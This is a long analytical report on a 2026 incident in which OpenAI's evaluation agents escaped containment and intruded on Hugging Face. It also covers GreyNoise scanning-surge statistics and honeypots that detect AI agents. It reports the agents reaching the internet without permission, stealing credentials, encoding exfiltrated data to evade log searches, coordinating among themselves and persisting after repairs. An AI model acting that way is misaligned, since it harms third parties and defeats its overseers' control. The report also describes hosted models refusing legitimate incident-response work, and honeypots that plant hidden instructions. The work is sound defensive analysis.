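Hugging Face's own telemetry was not enough to reconstruct the attack. The agents had used a code-testing service on another company's servers as their base. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that base and matched them with its own records, according to the extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. As in the Mexican and Taiwanese cases, investigators learned much of what they knew from material the attacker had left behind.

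The agents sent commands and stolen data through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face's own, so a list of known malicious addresses would not have flagged the traffic. They also encoded the data, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest only after working out the encoding.

Most of the agents' actions failed, and Hugging Face found that the thousands of failures hid the few successes. If each of the roughly 12,700 actions from Saturday to Monday had a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising an alert, the attack would have produced about 13 alerts over the three days. At least one alert would have been almost certain, but someone would still have had to find the attack's alerts among all the others.

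### What AI triage can and cannot do

Triage means sorting alerts by urgency before a person reads them, and a language model might help with it. On a day with 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, a model that kept 90% of the true alerts and removed 99% of the false ones would leave 9 true and 10 false. The share of true alerts would rise from 1% to 47%. At five minutes per alert, the analyst's work would fall from 84 hours to about an hour and a half.

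If the percentages hold, that largely solves the base-rate problem Axelsson described. But both percentages are invented, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rates for its own system. The percentages are also averages, so they don't show whether the model's errors occur separately or in clusters.

Suppose the model keeps 90% of true alarms on average, and all ten true alarms belong to one attack. If its errors are independent, the chance that it discards all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But the errors may be correlated. If all ten alarms come from a technique that the model mistakes for routine maintenance, it will discard all of them. In the extreme case, it keeps all ten alarms from each of nine attacks and none from a tenth, so it misses one attack entirely while still keeping 90% of true alarms on average.

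A capability jump makes correlated errors more likely, because a technique unfamiliar to the model is unfamiliar every time it appears. False alarms can be correlated too. For example, a software update that makes every server behave oddly might give the analyst 1,000 false alarms in one day after 99 days with none.

Adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. A second model with the same error rates but independent errors would keep, on average, 8.1 of the 9 true alarms and 0.1 of the 10 false ones. If it shared all the first model's errors, it would keep them all. People can provide a more independent check by reading a random sample of what the model discards. If the model has discarded all ten true alarms and 990 false ones, someone who reads 50 of them has about a 40% chance of finding at least one true alarm.

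The order in which the system combines and discards alerts also matters. Vectra AI, a security company, argues that the individual anomalies at Hugging Face were just noise and that only connecting them revealed an attack. If so, a model that judged each alert separately could have discarded the evidence. Uetz and colleagues' method avoids this problem by scoring each alert partly by the alerts near it.

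### Refusals during the investigation

Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, it had to find out what the agents had done, which credentials they had taken and whether they still had access. Reading thousands of commands by hand would have been impractical, so the team tried to use leading commercial models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish them from an attacker's.

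The team switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that led the AI Security Institute's comparison that month, and ran it on its own servers. The model decoded the agents' hidden data and helped rebuild the timeline, list the exposed credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model privately also kept the attack data, which included the company's credentials, on its own systems.

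The agents had no such difficulty, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the evaluation. Hugging Face called this an asymmetry but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before an incident. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so the advice suits it commercially, but the reasoning holds for any victim that needs to analyse an attack quickly. SANS, a security training organisation, thought the refusals deserved more attention than the break-in.

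Refusals can widen the detection gap by increasing D, the time needed to produce a detection. A team that can't analyse the attack can't extract indicators of compromise or write behavioural rules from it. If an investigation takes three days instead of three hours, every organisation waiting for its results gets them nearly three days later.

Providers can address this by checking an organisation's identity in advance. They can't simply trust users who say they are investigating an attack, because the operators of GTG-1002 also claimed to be doing defensive work. In its first announcement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged others to apply.

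OpenAI's programme helps organisations that apply before they need it, but a company that has just discovered an intrusion may not have time to apply. The programme also does not change other providers' safeguards. According to noze, the models that refused Hugging Face's requests were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, so OpenAI's programme would not have prevented those refusals.

Attackers can therefore use open-weight models to escape a provider's monitoring, but victims can also use them to investigate without a provider's permission.

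### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's technical report describes several signals that came before the attack or before OpenAI knew whose attack it was.

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
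| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for reachable services on a network | Responders traced it to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage led responders to signs that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, then resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by unknown AI agents | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
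| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched ones from Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

The 27 June alert came 12 days before 9 July, when the recovered actions begin, and 14 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Measured from late May, the lead time was about six weeks. OpenAI controlled the computers and could have stopped the evaluation within hours without a new detection, so its D was a fraction of a day and the alert came much earlier than it needed to. Twelve days would have been too short in the earlier example, where defenders needed 14 to write and install a new detection.

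The alert was also accurate. Responders investigated it and correctly linked it to the evaluation. That explanation seems to have reassured them, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Roughly half of the alerts at NCSA had likewise matched real activity that turned out to be legitimate, and analysts become used to closing such cases.

A more useful question on 27 June would have been whether the activity had gone beyond the place where the test was meant to happen. A simple decision rule is to stop the evaluation if

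p × H > C,

where p is the chance that agents will harm systems outside the test, H is the cost of that harm and C is the cost of stopping. If stopping costs one day of work and a breach would cost 200, it is worth stopping whenever p exceeds 0.5%. These costs are invented, and everyone now knows how the story ended. Still, the responders had already found that agents were using a shared service to move through the network, and a threshold that low leaves little room for deciding to continue.

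Under a new OpenAI rule that requires no such estimate, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The port sweep alert was real, so the rule would have stopped the evaluation on 27 June if the alert had been rated that severe.

It would also have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors. Responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. A pause at 12:33, 30 minutes after the alert, would have come more than two hours before the agents read those secrets.

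But stopping an evaluation is not enough without a rule for restarting it. On 5 July, OpenAI shut down the affected service, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes it knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July the agents were back on the internet. If OpenAI had paused on 27 June and resumed after a similar repair, it might only have delayed the breach. A safer rule would keep an evaluation stopped until someone other than its organisers had tried and failed to escape the repaired environment. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

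The May observation that agents had already found ways to communicate and access the internet would have been useful at that point, but it had not reached the people deciding whether the July repairs were sufficient. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could".

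OpenAI also had language models that read other models' written reasoning and flag dangerous intentions, but it had not been running them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate by running them on the recorded logs afterwards, and it gives no false alarm rate. It had also used what it learned from the incident to make its review monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Even if the estimate is right, the warning may be much shorter than the 12 days that the port-sweep alert provided.

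### Two investigations of one attack

For several days, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face knew what had happened on its systems but not which model was responsible. OpenAI knew from 19 July that its agents had misbehaved on OpenAI's own network.

They made the connection almost by accident, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in.

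Hugging Face then told OpenAI that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI could have recognised the name immediately if it had received it on 16 July. The public disclosure contained no such indicators, and OpenAI's inquiry the next day was about the safety of its own data. Two days later, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. A private message listing the server names in Hugging Face's logs might have prevented that, without accusing OpenAI in public on incomplete evidence.

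The victim of this intrusion held an indicator that the provider needed in order to search its own logs, whereas GTG-1002's possible victims had needed indicators from the provider to search theirs.

### Ordinary failures or a new kind of attacker

Some security engineers think the role of AI in this case has been exaggerated. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a major operational failure. The agents had been trained to find weaknesses, and OpenAI placed them in an environment where they all had access to one internet-connected service. Web browser designers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break out of any isolated environment, so they add further barriers and monitoring. Horatau argues that most of what OpenAI presents as the models' ability resulted from the combination of the models and the environment they ran in.

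The evidence from Hugging Face partly supports this. According to its timeline, a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws, and noze traces the worst of the damage to ordinary mistakes, such as an account with far more privileges than it needed. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software from its public products. Ability alone can't easily explain that difference.

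OpenAI considers the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The article draws on an investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises and doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

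At Hugging Face, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds throughout Saturday. An analyst would have needed 128 hours to spend a minute on each action. The agents were also unusually persistent, and rebuilt their tools and continued each time they lost one of their short-lived working environments. Rapid7, a security company, points out that many detection procedures still assume a pause between the stages of an attack, in which analysts can catch up.

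Some of that persistence came from the test. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more computation than its customers get. But an attacker could obtain the same behaviour with just a difficult target and enough money for the computation.

Both views are partly right. Ordinary failures explain how the agents got in and why one credential opened so much. The number of actions explains why Hugging Face's alerts were hard to connect. But speed does not explain why the attack lasted until Monday. The agents took six hours and 36 minutes to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access to several clusters. Given a clear alert at the start, the NCSA analyst who took almost three and a half hours to stop a break-in would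 have had more than enough time.

For this attack, having someone respond on Saturday evening might have helped more than any new detection method. But in the cloud attack that Anthropic described in September, the intruder gained full control in only about three hours, so a response as fast as NCSA's would have come too late.

Hugging Face's conclusion is consistent with both explanations: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." A badly configured account might have gone unnoticed for years when an attacker had to choose which entry points to try. An attacker that tries thousands in a weekend is much more likely to find it.

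### Would existing rules have caught it?

After the incident, security companies explained how their products would have detected it. Elastic, for example, matched each stage of the attack to behavioural rules that its customers could already switch on, including some that flag access to credential files or connections to unusual destinations. It is plausible that these rules would have detected the attack, because the individual techniques were familiar.

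Elastic's claim is still untested. Matching a stage to a rule shows only that somebody had thought of that behaviour. Detection would also have required that Hugging Face's servers recorded the right data, that the rule matched this version of the technique, and that the customer had not exempted the programs involved. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study of exclusions gives good reason to worry about exemptions. Elastic also chose its rules after reading what the attackers had done, whereas a customer in early July would have had to choose without knowing.

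Several systems at Hugging Face raised alerts, but these did not lead to action in time. Having every detection rule in place and working moderately well would not have solved that problem. If an attack has five stages, each with a rule that has an independent 50% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is already 97%. But a further low-priority alert on a Saturday night might have sat in the queue with the others.

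A fair test would run the rules, with a typical customer's exemptions, over Hugging Face's telemetry from the attack and the weeks before it. It would count the false alarms in the weeks before the attack and record the time and priority of the first alert on 11 July. Elastic would have a strong case if the rules produced one urgent alert before 22:43 and few false ones in the preceding weeks.

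## Scanning surges that precede the disclosure of new flaws

Hugging Face's own alerts could warn it only after the agents reached its servers. Traffic elsewhere on the internet might give an earlier warning, because many attackers look for vulnerable devices before they attack them. GreyNoise, which records this traffic and sells the results, reports that attackers often probe a manufacturer's products more than usual in the weeks before it announces a new flaw. The claim is plausible, but chance alone would produce much of the pattern.

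### How internet sensors work

An internet sensor is a computer at an address with no legitimate users, so nearly everything that contacts it is a scan, an attack or a mistake. *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (2023) explains that a network monitoring hundreds of thousands of unused addresses can detect even a moderately paced scan within seconds, if the scanner picks its targets at random. Suppose it tries s addresses a second and the network has m sensors. IPv4, the older internet protocol, has 2³² addresses (about 4.3 billion), so the average wait until the scanner hits a sensor is

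2³² / (m × s) seconds.

At 10,000 probes a second, a network of 500,000 sensors would detect the scan in about 0.9 seconds, and a network of 5,000 would take 86 seconds.

A sensor that never replies records little more than an attempted connection. GreyNoise's sensors do reply, and some imitate real products. According to Risky Business, a security news outlet, they can also capture the whole exploit by forwarding the attack to a data centre that runs the real software. GreyNoise then tags the activity. One tag might mark attempts to exploit a particular old flaw in a firewall, and another password guessing against the same firewall.

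Counts of scanning addresses can be misleading. GreyNoise's *Ghost Fleet* describes a week in which 242,666 new scanning addresses appeared, all apparently in Hong Kong, and 99.7% of them never completed a connection. Anyone can forge the sender's address on a first message, but the reply then goes to the forged address, so the connection fails. GreyNoise therefore couldn't confirm that the traffic came from those addresses.

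Sensors also miss attackers who don't scan. Commercial services such as Shodan keep searchable lists of devices on the internet, and anyone with an account can search for every Fortinet firewall. In CyberWire's *The CVE countdown clock* (2025), Bob Rudis, GreyNoise's vice president of data science, says the most capable attackers stopped making regular inventory scans after security companies began to report on them. They still need fresh lists now and then, and Rudis suspects they get them by trying old exploits, which defenders ignore because they fixed those flaws long ago.

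### The two GreyNoise studies

GreyNoise (2025) published its first study in July 2025. It concerned edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. The researchers counted the addresses that targeted each technology each day. According to HEAL Security's *Threat Actors Exploitation Attempts Spikes as an Early Indicator*, a day with x_t addresses counted as a surge if it passed two thresholds:

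x_t > median(x) + 2 × IQR(x)

x_t > μ(t−14, t+14) + 2σ(t−14, t+14).

The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the daily counts. If a typical day has 100 addresses and the middle half of days have between 80 and 120, the first threshold is 180. The second threshold uses the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the four weeks around the day being tested. Those four weeks include the two after the surge, so the rule works on old records but not as a live alarm. A defender who waited 14 days to confirm a surge would often find the new flaw already public.

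The second study, GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero*, appeared in April 2026. It used 147.8 million sessions (separate exchanges with a sensor) and measured both sessions and addresses.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From September 2024 | 14 December 2025 to 27 March 2026 |
| Vendors | 8 | 18 |
| Surges | 216 | 104 |
| What counts as a match | A new CVE in the same technology | A new CVE from the same vendor |
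| Matched within three weeks | 50% | About 50% |
| Matched within six weeks | 80% | 65% |
| Different CVEs matched | Under 30 | 33 |

The eight vendors in the first study were Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix, Ivanti, Palo Alto Networks, Juniper, MikroTik and SonicWall. GreyNoise also looked at other edge technologies but reported only those where the pattern appeared. Rudis says the team dropped D-Link and Linksys because they have so many flaws and attackers probe them constantly. Even among the eight, he would not rely on surges against Citrix or MikroTik. Choosing vendors this way raises the success rate, so the 80% doesn't apply to edge devices in general. Stephen Kowski of the security company SlashNext also hesitated to treat the pattern as a rule, according to SC Media's *Spikes in hacker activity seen six weeks before a new CVE*.

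The small number of CVEs is a further reason for caution. About 173 of the 216 surges were matched to fewer than 30 CVEs, or roughly six surges per CVE. A few serious flaws in heavily attacked products could account for much of the result.

The second study also casts doubt on the first one's method of measuring surges, which counted only IP addresses. Its researchers found that a rise in the number of sessions was the warning sign, and advised, "When you see only an IP spike, do not assume a vulnerability is coming" (CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability*). GreyNoise's *Introducing Vendor CVE and Tag Spike* (2026) announced a service that tells paying customers when activity against a vendor jumps, and its example alert also counted only addresses.

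### Nine days or eleven

CyberScoop gives the median warning in the second study as nine days, while most other reports give 11. Both figures are probably right. GreyNoise's *The internet changes before the advisory drops* gives a median of 11 days for the 68 surges matched to a disclosure. Of these, 49% came within 10 days of the disclosure and 78%, or about 53 surges, within 21. The median for those 53 must be no more than 10 days, so the nine-day figure evidently excludes matches that took longer than three weeks. The 11-day figure better summarizes all the matches, but it excludes the 36 surges with no match.

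GreyNoise counts days until the flaw becomes public, so neither figure is L, the lead time before the first attack. Attackers may already be using the flaw by then. GreyNoise cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that exploitation now begins seven days before disclosure on average. Subtracting seven from eleven leaves about four days, though this mixes a mean with a median from a different set of flaws. John Bambenek, a security consultant, interpreted the first study more pessimistically. He thought that attackers can act freely for about six weeks before the vendor can respond, which would mean that some surges are the attacks themselves.

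The best-known example is CVE-2026-20127, a flaw in Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN Controller rated 10, the maximum severity score. Cisco disclosed it on 25 February 2026, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive. GreyNoise counted eight surges against Cisco products before the disclosure, the first 39 days earlier, on about 17 January. SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures* (2026) dates the last five to 7 February, 16 February (two), 19 February and 23 February. In that period the number of addresses fell by 81% to 95% while sessions rose, which GreyNoise interprets as a shift from broad searching to a few operators attacking chosen targets.

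Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the earliest surge as exploitation of the flaw itself. GreyNoise more cautiously calls it "Cisco-targeting activity", which could include password guessing or attempts on a flaw from 2011. The gaps between the last four dates are nine, three and four days, so they do not shrink steadily, although GreyNoise calls the sequence a countdown. In January nobody could have known whether a disclosure would come in two days, in 39 days or not at all. Fortinet's customers had much less time before the disclosure of another serious zero-day, CVE-2026-24858, because the surge came one day earlier.

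### How much of this is chance?

Vendors of edge devices disclose flaws often, so a new CVE will follow many surges even if the two are unrelated. Tenable's *Why Early Visibility Matters* counts 63,862 CVEs from all vendors between January 2024 and September 2025, or about 100 a day. If a vendor discloses flaws at random times, on average every d weeks, the chance of at least one disclosure in the next w weeks is

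1 − e^(−w/d).

If a vendor discloses flaws at random times, averaging one disclosure every four weeks, the chance of at least one is 53% in any three-week period and 78% in any six-week period. In the first GreyNoise study, a disclosure followed 50% of scanning surges within three weeks and 80% within six. If a vendor published on a fixed four-week schedule, 75% of all three-week periods and every six-week period would include a disclosure.

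The timing of the matches provides another check. If surges are a warning sign of new flaws, disclosures should bunch in the first weeks after a surge. If the two are unrelated and disclosures come at a constant rate, a 50% chance of a match within three weeks becomes 75% within six, because half of the surges still unmatched after three weeks get a match in the next three. The first study's 80% is close to that, so it shows little bunching. The second study initially appears to show more, with about 53 surges matched within three weeks and only 15 more in the following three.

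But a mix of vendors that disclose flaws at different rates can produce the same numbers. Suppose half the surges hit vendors that disclose a flaw every 12 days on average, and half hit vendors that do so every 15 weeks. Even if surges and flaws were unconnected, 50% of the surges would be followed by a disclosure from the same vendor within three weeks and 65% within six, which is what GreyNoise found. Surges also don't hit vendors at random. Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege* finds that attackers persistently exploit the same eleven vendors. GreyNoise published on 20 April, so it had less than six weeks of follow-up for surges after 9 March. That lowers the six-week figure and makes disclosures look more concentrated in the first three weeks than they are.

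GreyNoise compared its result with chance, and SC Media reports that the three-week matches were "36% more than would normally occur by chance". If that is a relative increase, the chance rate was about 37%. If it means 36 percentage points, the chance rate was about 15%, which would correspond to one disclosure every 18 weeks. That seems too rare for companies like Cisco and Fortinet, so the relative reading is more likely. If so, about 39 of the 53 matches would have happened by chance, and only the other 14 suggest a real connection.

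The 104 surges aren't independent, since eight of them preceded the same Cisco flaw. If they were independent, the 14 extra matches would be strong evidence, 2.8 standard deviations above chance. If surges came in pairs that succeed or fail together, the result would be only 2.0 standard deviations above chance, near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A better test would keep each vendor's real disclosure dates, shift the whole series of surges against that vendor by a random number of days, and count the matches again. Repeating this thousands of times would show how many matches to expect by chance, given when each vendor tends to disclose flaws and how the surges against it cluster. The result would also depend on which CVEs count, because nearly any surge against a large vendor will match one if every minor flaw is included.

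No independent group appears to have repeated either study. In the closest academic work, *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel used their own network of cloud sensors to study two years of exploitation. They modelled the life cycles of known flaws but did not test whether surges predict new ones.

Even if the correlation is real, attackers may not have known about the coming flaw. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, says that the first flaw found in a product often leads researchers to look for others nearby. That first flaw could also attract attackers, so a surge and a later disclosure might share a cause. Other surges may have nothing to do with flaws. GreyNoise's *Spike in attacks targeting digital video recorders in Ukraine* reports that attempts to exploit Hikvision cameras rose for nine days during Russian strikes and then stopped. GreyNoise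 could not say whether the attempts and the strikes were linked.

Andrew Morris, GreyNoise's founder, told CyberScoop that the pattern is "like clockwork now". His company's report more cautiously presents its findings as "hypotheses worth investigating, not as validated detection logic", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

Warnings GreyNoise publishes before the outcome is known would make better evidence, because nobody can pick them to fit the outcome. In October 2025, GreyNoise warned of a 500% surge in scanning of Palo Alto login pages. ThaiCERT's *Massive 500% Surge in Scanning Activity Targeting Palo Alto Networks Login Portals* (2025) reports that these scans shared a software fingerprint with scans that had preceded two Cisco zero-days. A shared fingerprint is a more specific clue than a high scan count because it links the new activity to particular tools.

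GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (July 2026) flagged surges against products from Fortinet, Cisco, Ivanti and Netgear in a single week, including one against Fortinet at about 298 times the normal daily level. It said that such surges had preceded new disclosures "or renewed exploitation affecting the same vendor". The warning was hard to prove wrong, because either outcome would confirm it and it set no deadline.

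### Acting on a warning that names no flaw

A warning that names only Fortinet gives analysts nothing to base a signature on, so they can't start work on a detection until somebody identifies the flaw or records an attack. Defenders can still take precautions that work against many different flaws. The precautions in the table below come from GreyNoise and Rudis, but the last column is a judgement.

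| Precaution | Benefit if a flaw follows | Cost if none does |
|---|---|---|
| Record more from the vendor's devices, including full network traffic | The team can search for earlier attacks once the flaw is public | Storage and processing fees |
| Restrict who can reach the devices' login and management pages | Many attackers can't reach the flaw | Inconvenience for remote staff |
| Prepare an emergency patching plan | The fix goes in sooner | A few meetings |
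| Block the scanning addresses | The devices may stay off attackers' lists | Little, apart from occasional mistakes |

Extra recording is probably the most useful step for detection. Rudis says that even the largest companies can't afford to capture everything from all their devices all year, so a warning helps them choose where to spend the money. Eleven days is enough time to turn on the extra recording. If an attack comes before the disclosure, they will already have the evidence when a detection rule becomes available.

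Blocking is less dependable, because over half of the most dangerous exploit attempts in the second half of 2025 came from addresses that GreyNoise had never seen before, according to ThreatCluster's *2026 GreyNoise Report Reveals New Exploitation Patterns* (2026). GreyNoise argues that blocking the early scans keeps a device off the list that attackers use later, whatever address they attack from, but this can't help against an attacker who gets the list from Shodan.

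False warnings are a serious problem because surges are so frequent. Defenders who responded to every one would be on alert most of the time and would soon treat that as normal. The 104 surges in the second study average one per vendor every 18 days. If surges came at random, a defender who stayed on alert for three weeks after each would be on alert 69% of the time. The actual figure would be somewhat lower because surges cluster.

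An average warning should change little about what defenders do. As with the decision to stop OpenAI's evaluation, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than what it would save multiplied by the chance of needing it. On the likelier reading of GreyNoise's result, the chance of a disclosure is about 37% in an ordinary three weeks and 51% after a surge. A surge should therefore change the decision only for precautions that cost between 37% and 51% of what they would save. Those that cost less, which usually include restricting access to management pages, are worth taking permanently, and those that cost more aren't worth taking even after a surge.

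Some warnings deserve more weight than others. GreyNoise is most confident when sessions and addresses jump together, and those surges came 21 days before disclosure. A surge against a vendor that rarely discloses flaws would also be more informative, if the link between surges and disclosures holds for such vendors. The type of activity seems less useful. A disclosure followed 57% of the 42 scanning surges and 42% of the 12 surges in attempts to run code remotely, but two more matches in the smaller group would have erased the difference.

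### What AI changes

An attacker who has an AI model read a product's code can find a flaw without sending traffic to anyone else's device, so the first traffic a sensor records may be the finished exploit. An attack on Citrix gateways in September 2026 looked like this, although GreyNoise does not attribute it to AI. On 24 September, a volunteer-run sensor in GreyNoise's network received an attempt from one IP address to exploit an undisclosed flaw. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* (2026) reports that behavioural detections labelled the activity malicious within seconds, although no rule for the flaw existed. The flaw was disclosed more than three days later.

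This warning gave less notice than a typical surge does, but it was much more useful because GreyNoise had recorded a real attack, which could be used to write a detection rule or alert Citrix. The warning also depended on luck, since the attacker happened to target a sensor. An attacker who carefully checked targets beforehand might never touch one.

Cheap AI agents could have the opposite effect and make attackers noisier. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* (2026) describes a supporting case from August 2026, in which a probably Russian-speaking attacker used AI to develop, test and use exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program. GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's address since early July, about eight weeks earlier, for attacks on products from Palo Alto, Ubiquiti, Citrix, SonicWall and Proxmox. Those attacks would not have triggered a surge alarm for PaperCut, because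 they targeted other vendors. Blocking the address would have worked, at least until the attacker changed it.

One case can't establish that AI has increased scanning overall, and it is hard to tell from sensor data who or what is behind a scan. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes scanners that falsely identified themselves as AI companies' web crawlers while looking for exposed passwords and keys. The name a scanner gives is therefore poor evidence that an AI model is directing it.

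If agents start probing everything constantly, surges will become harder to see. The thresholds in the first study rise with the ordinary level of activity and its variation, so constant heavy probing would hide an attacker's preparations. GreyNoise had already dropped D-Link and Linksys for this reason.

AI is also making disclosures more likely to follow surges by chance, because it helps researchers find more flaws. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws at 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. If a vendor that used to disclose a flaw every four weeks speeds up by the same factor, the chance of a disclosure in any three weeks rises from 53% to 93%. GreyNoise could then report that a new CVE follows more than nine surges in ten, even if the two were unrelated. To keep its warnings informative, it would have to predict something rarer, such as a severe flaw in one named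 product by a stated date.

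## Decoys that attract and identify AI attackers

The internet sensors that count scans are a simple kind of honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users. More elaborate honeypots let attackers in and record what they do. Some can also show whether the attacker is a person, a script or an AI agent, and which model the agent runs on.

A honeypot largely avoids the base-rate problem that Axelsson described. Imagine an alarm that goes off at every contact. Its detection rate and false alarm rate are both 100%, so they cancel out in Bayes' theorem and leave

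P(I|A) = P(I).

On Axelsson's imaginary site, where 20 of a million daily records came from intrusions, an alarm that fired on every record would be right 0.002% of the time. On a honeypot where nine contacts in ten are hostile, an alarm that fired on every contact would be right 90% of the time. This alarm needs no description of the attack, so it can catch a new technique on its first use. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) add in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, that honeypots spare operators the tedious search for an attack among harmless records.

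Decoys can also receive harmless contacts. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy that imitated a server for language models. Somebody added it to a "free" AI service, and it then received a real coding session, including the session history and a list of working folders. The sender was probably a developer looking for free computing, not an attacker.

### Hidden instructions and response times

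Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, built one of the first honeypots for AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy server that accepts logins over SSH, the usual protocol for administering servers remotely. Reworr and Volkov hid instructions to language models in its welcome message, in some files and in the output of common commands. One message offered a secret command that required the name of the first US president. A language model might read this and comply, while a script would ignore it.

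A person might also follow a hidden instruction, so Reworr and Volkov measured response times too. Their own GPT-4o test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. Most scripts were just as fast, so speed alone can't identify an agent. Reworr and Volkov counted an attacker as a potential agent if it followed a hidden instruction, and as a confirmed agent if it also responded quickly.

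The honeypot ran on ten internet addresses for about three months and recorded 8,130,731 contacts and eight potential AI agents. One session followed the instructions but often paused for more than 10 seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought a person was probably behind it.

Decoys also have a base-rate problem, because only about one in a million contacts came from a potential AI agent, although nearly all were hostile. A test that wrongly flagged one script in a million would have produced all eight results. The question about the president makes such errors unlikely, but most tests for AI agents are easier to pass by accident.

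By June 2026 the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 contacts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed agents. Only six of the potential agents had appeared in the last 8.5 million contacts, although attackers' use of AI had grown greatly over that period. Perhaps few agents attack servers of this kind, or newer agents ignore the hidden instructions. The honeypot also took far longer to collect the second eight million contacts than the first, so it may not have run at full size throughout.

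### Naming the model and the harness

Hidden instructions reveal at most that a language model is present. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attempt to identify the model and harness from what the attacker's software sends to a decoy. The title refers to a biblical story in which people gave away their origin by how they pronounced a word.

Their traps are working services that contain something worth stealing and require information in return. In one, an agent requesting a set of access keys must name the model it runs on, as if the protocol required it. It must then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The trap contains no instructions addressed to a language model, so a model has less to recognise as an attempt to manipulate it.

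The model name an agent declares is the best evidence of its identity, but agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs. On the access-key trap, 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model. The researchers therefore discard obvious placeholders and the names of retired models, then use the first name that remains. This method identified the model correctly in 89% of runs.

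If no usable name remains, they turn to writing style. Their software counts short sequences of two to five characters in everything the agent wrote and averages the results into a list of numbers, f. Each known model m has a template T_m, made in the same way from earlier test attacks. With μ as the average over all those test attacks, the software picks the model that maximises

cos(f − μ, T_m − μ),

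which measures how closely the new text and the template depart from the average in the same direction.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.6, Mistral Medium 3.5, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and ten Chinese models: two each from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families, plus Kimi K3, MiniMax M3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and Hy3. Most ran in three popular harnesses (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode), while Claude Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each run had one of seven goals, such as collecting credentials or getting in unnoticed.

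| Trap | Evidence | Right about the model | Right about the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server holding access keys | Declared name, writing style | 90–91% | Not tested |
| Desk that approves changes | Declared names, writing style for the model | 92% | 85% |
| SSH server | Declared names | 84% | 81% |
| Controller for a group of computers | How the harness handles secrets and delays | Not tested | 92% |

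Accuracy ranged from 100% for Grok 4.6 to 79% for Hy3. Classification based on writing style alone was correct in only 36% to 54% of runs, compared with 7% for random guessing among 15 models. Results barely changed when the researchers tested on a harness or goal they had left out of the training data.

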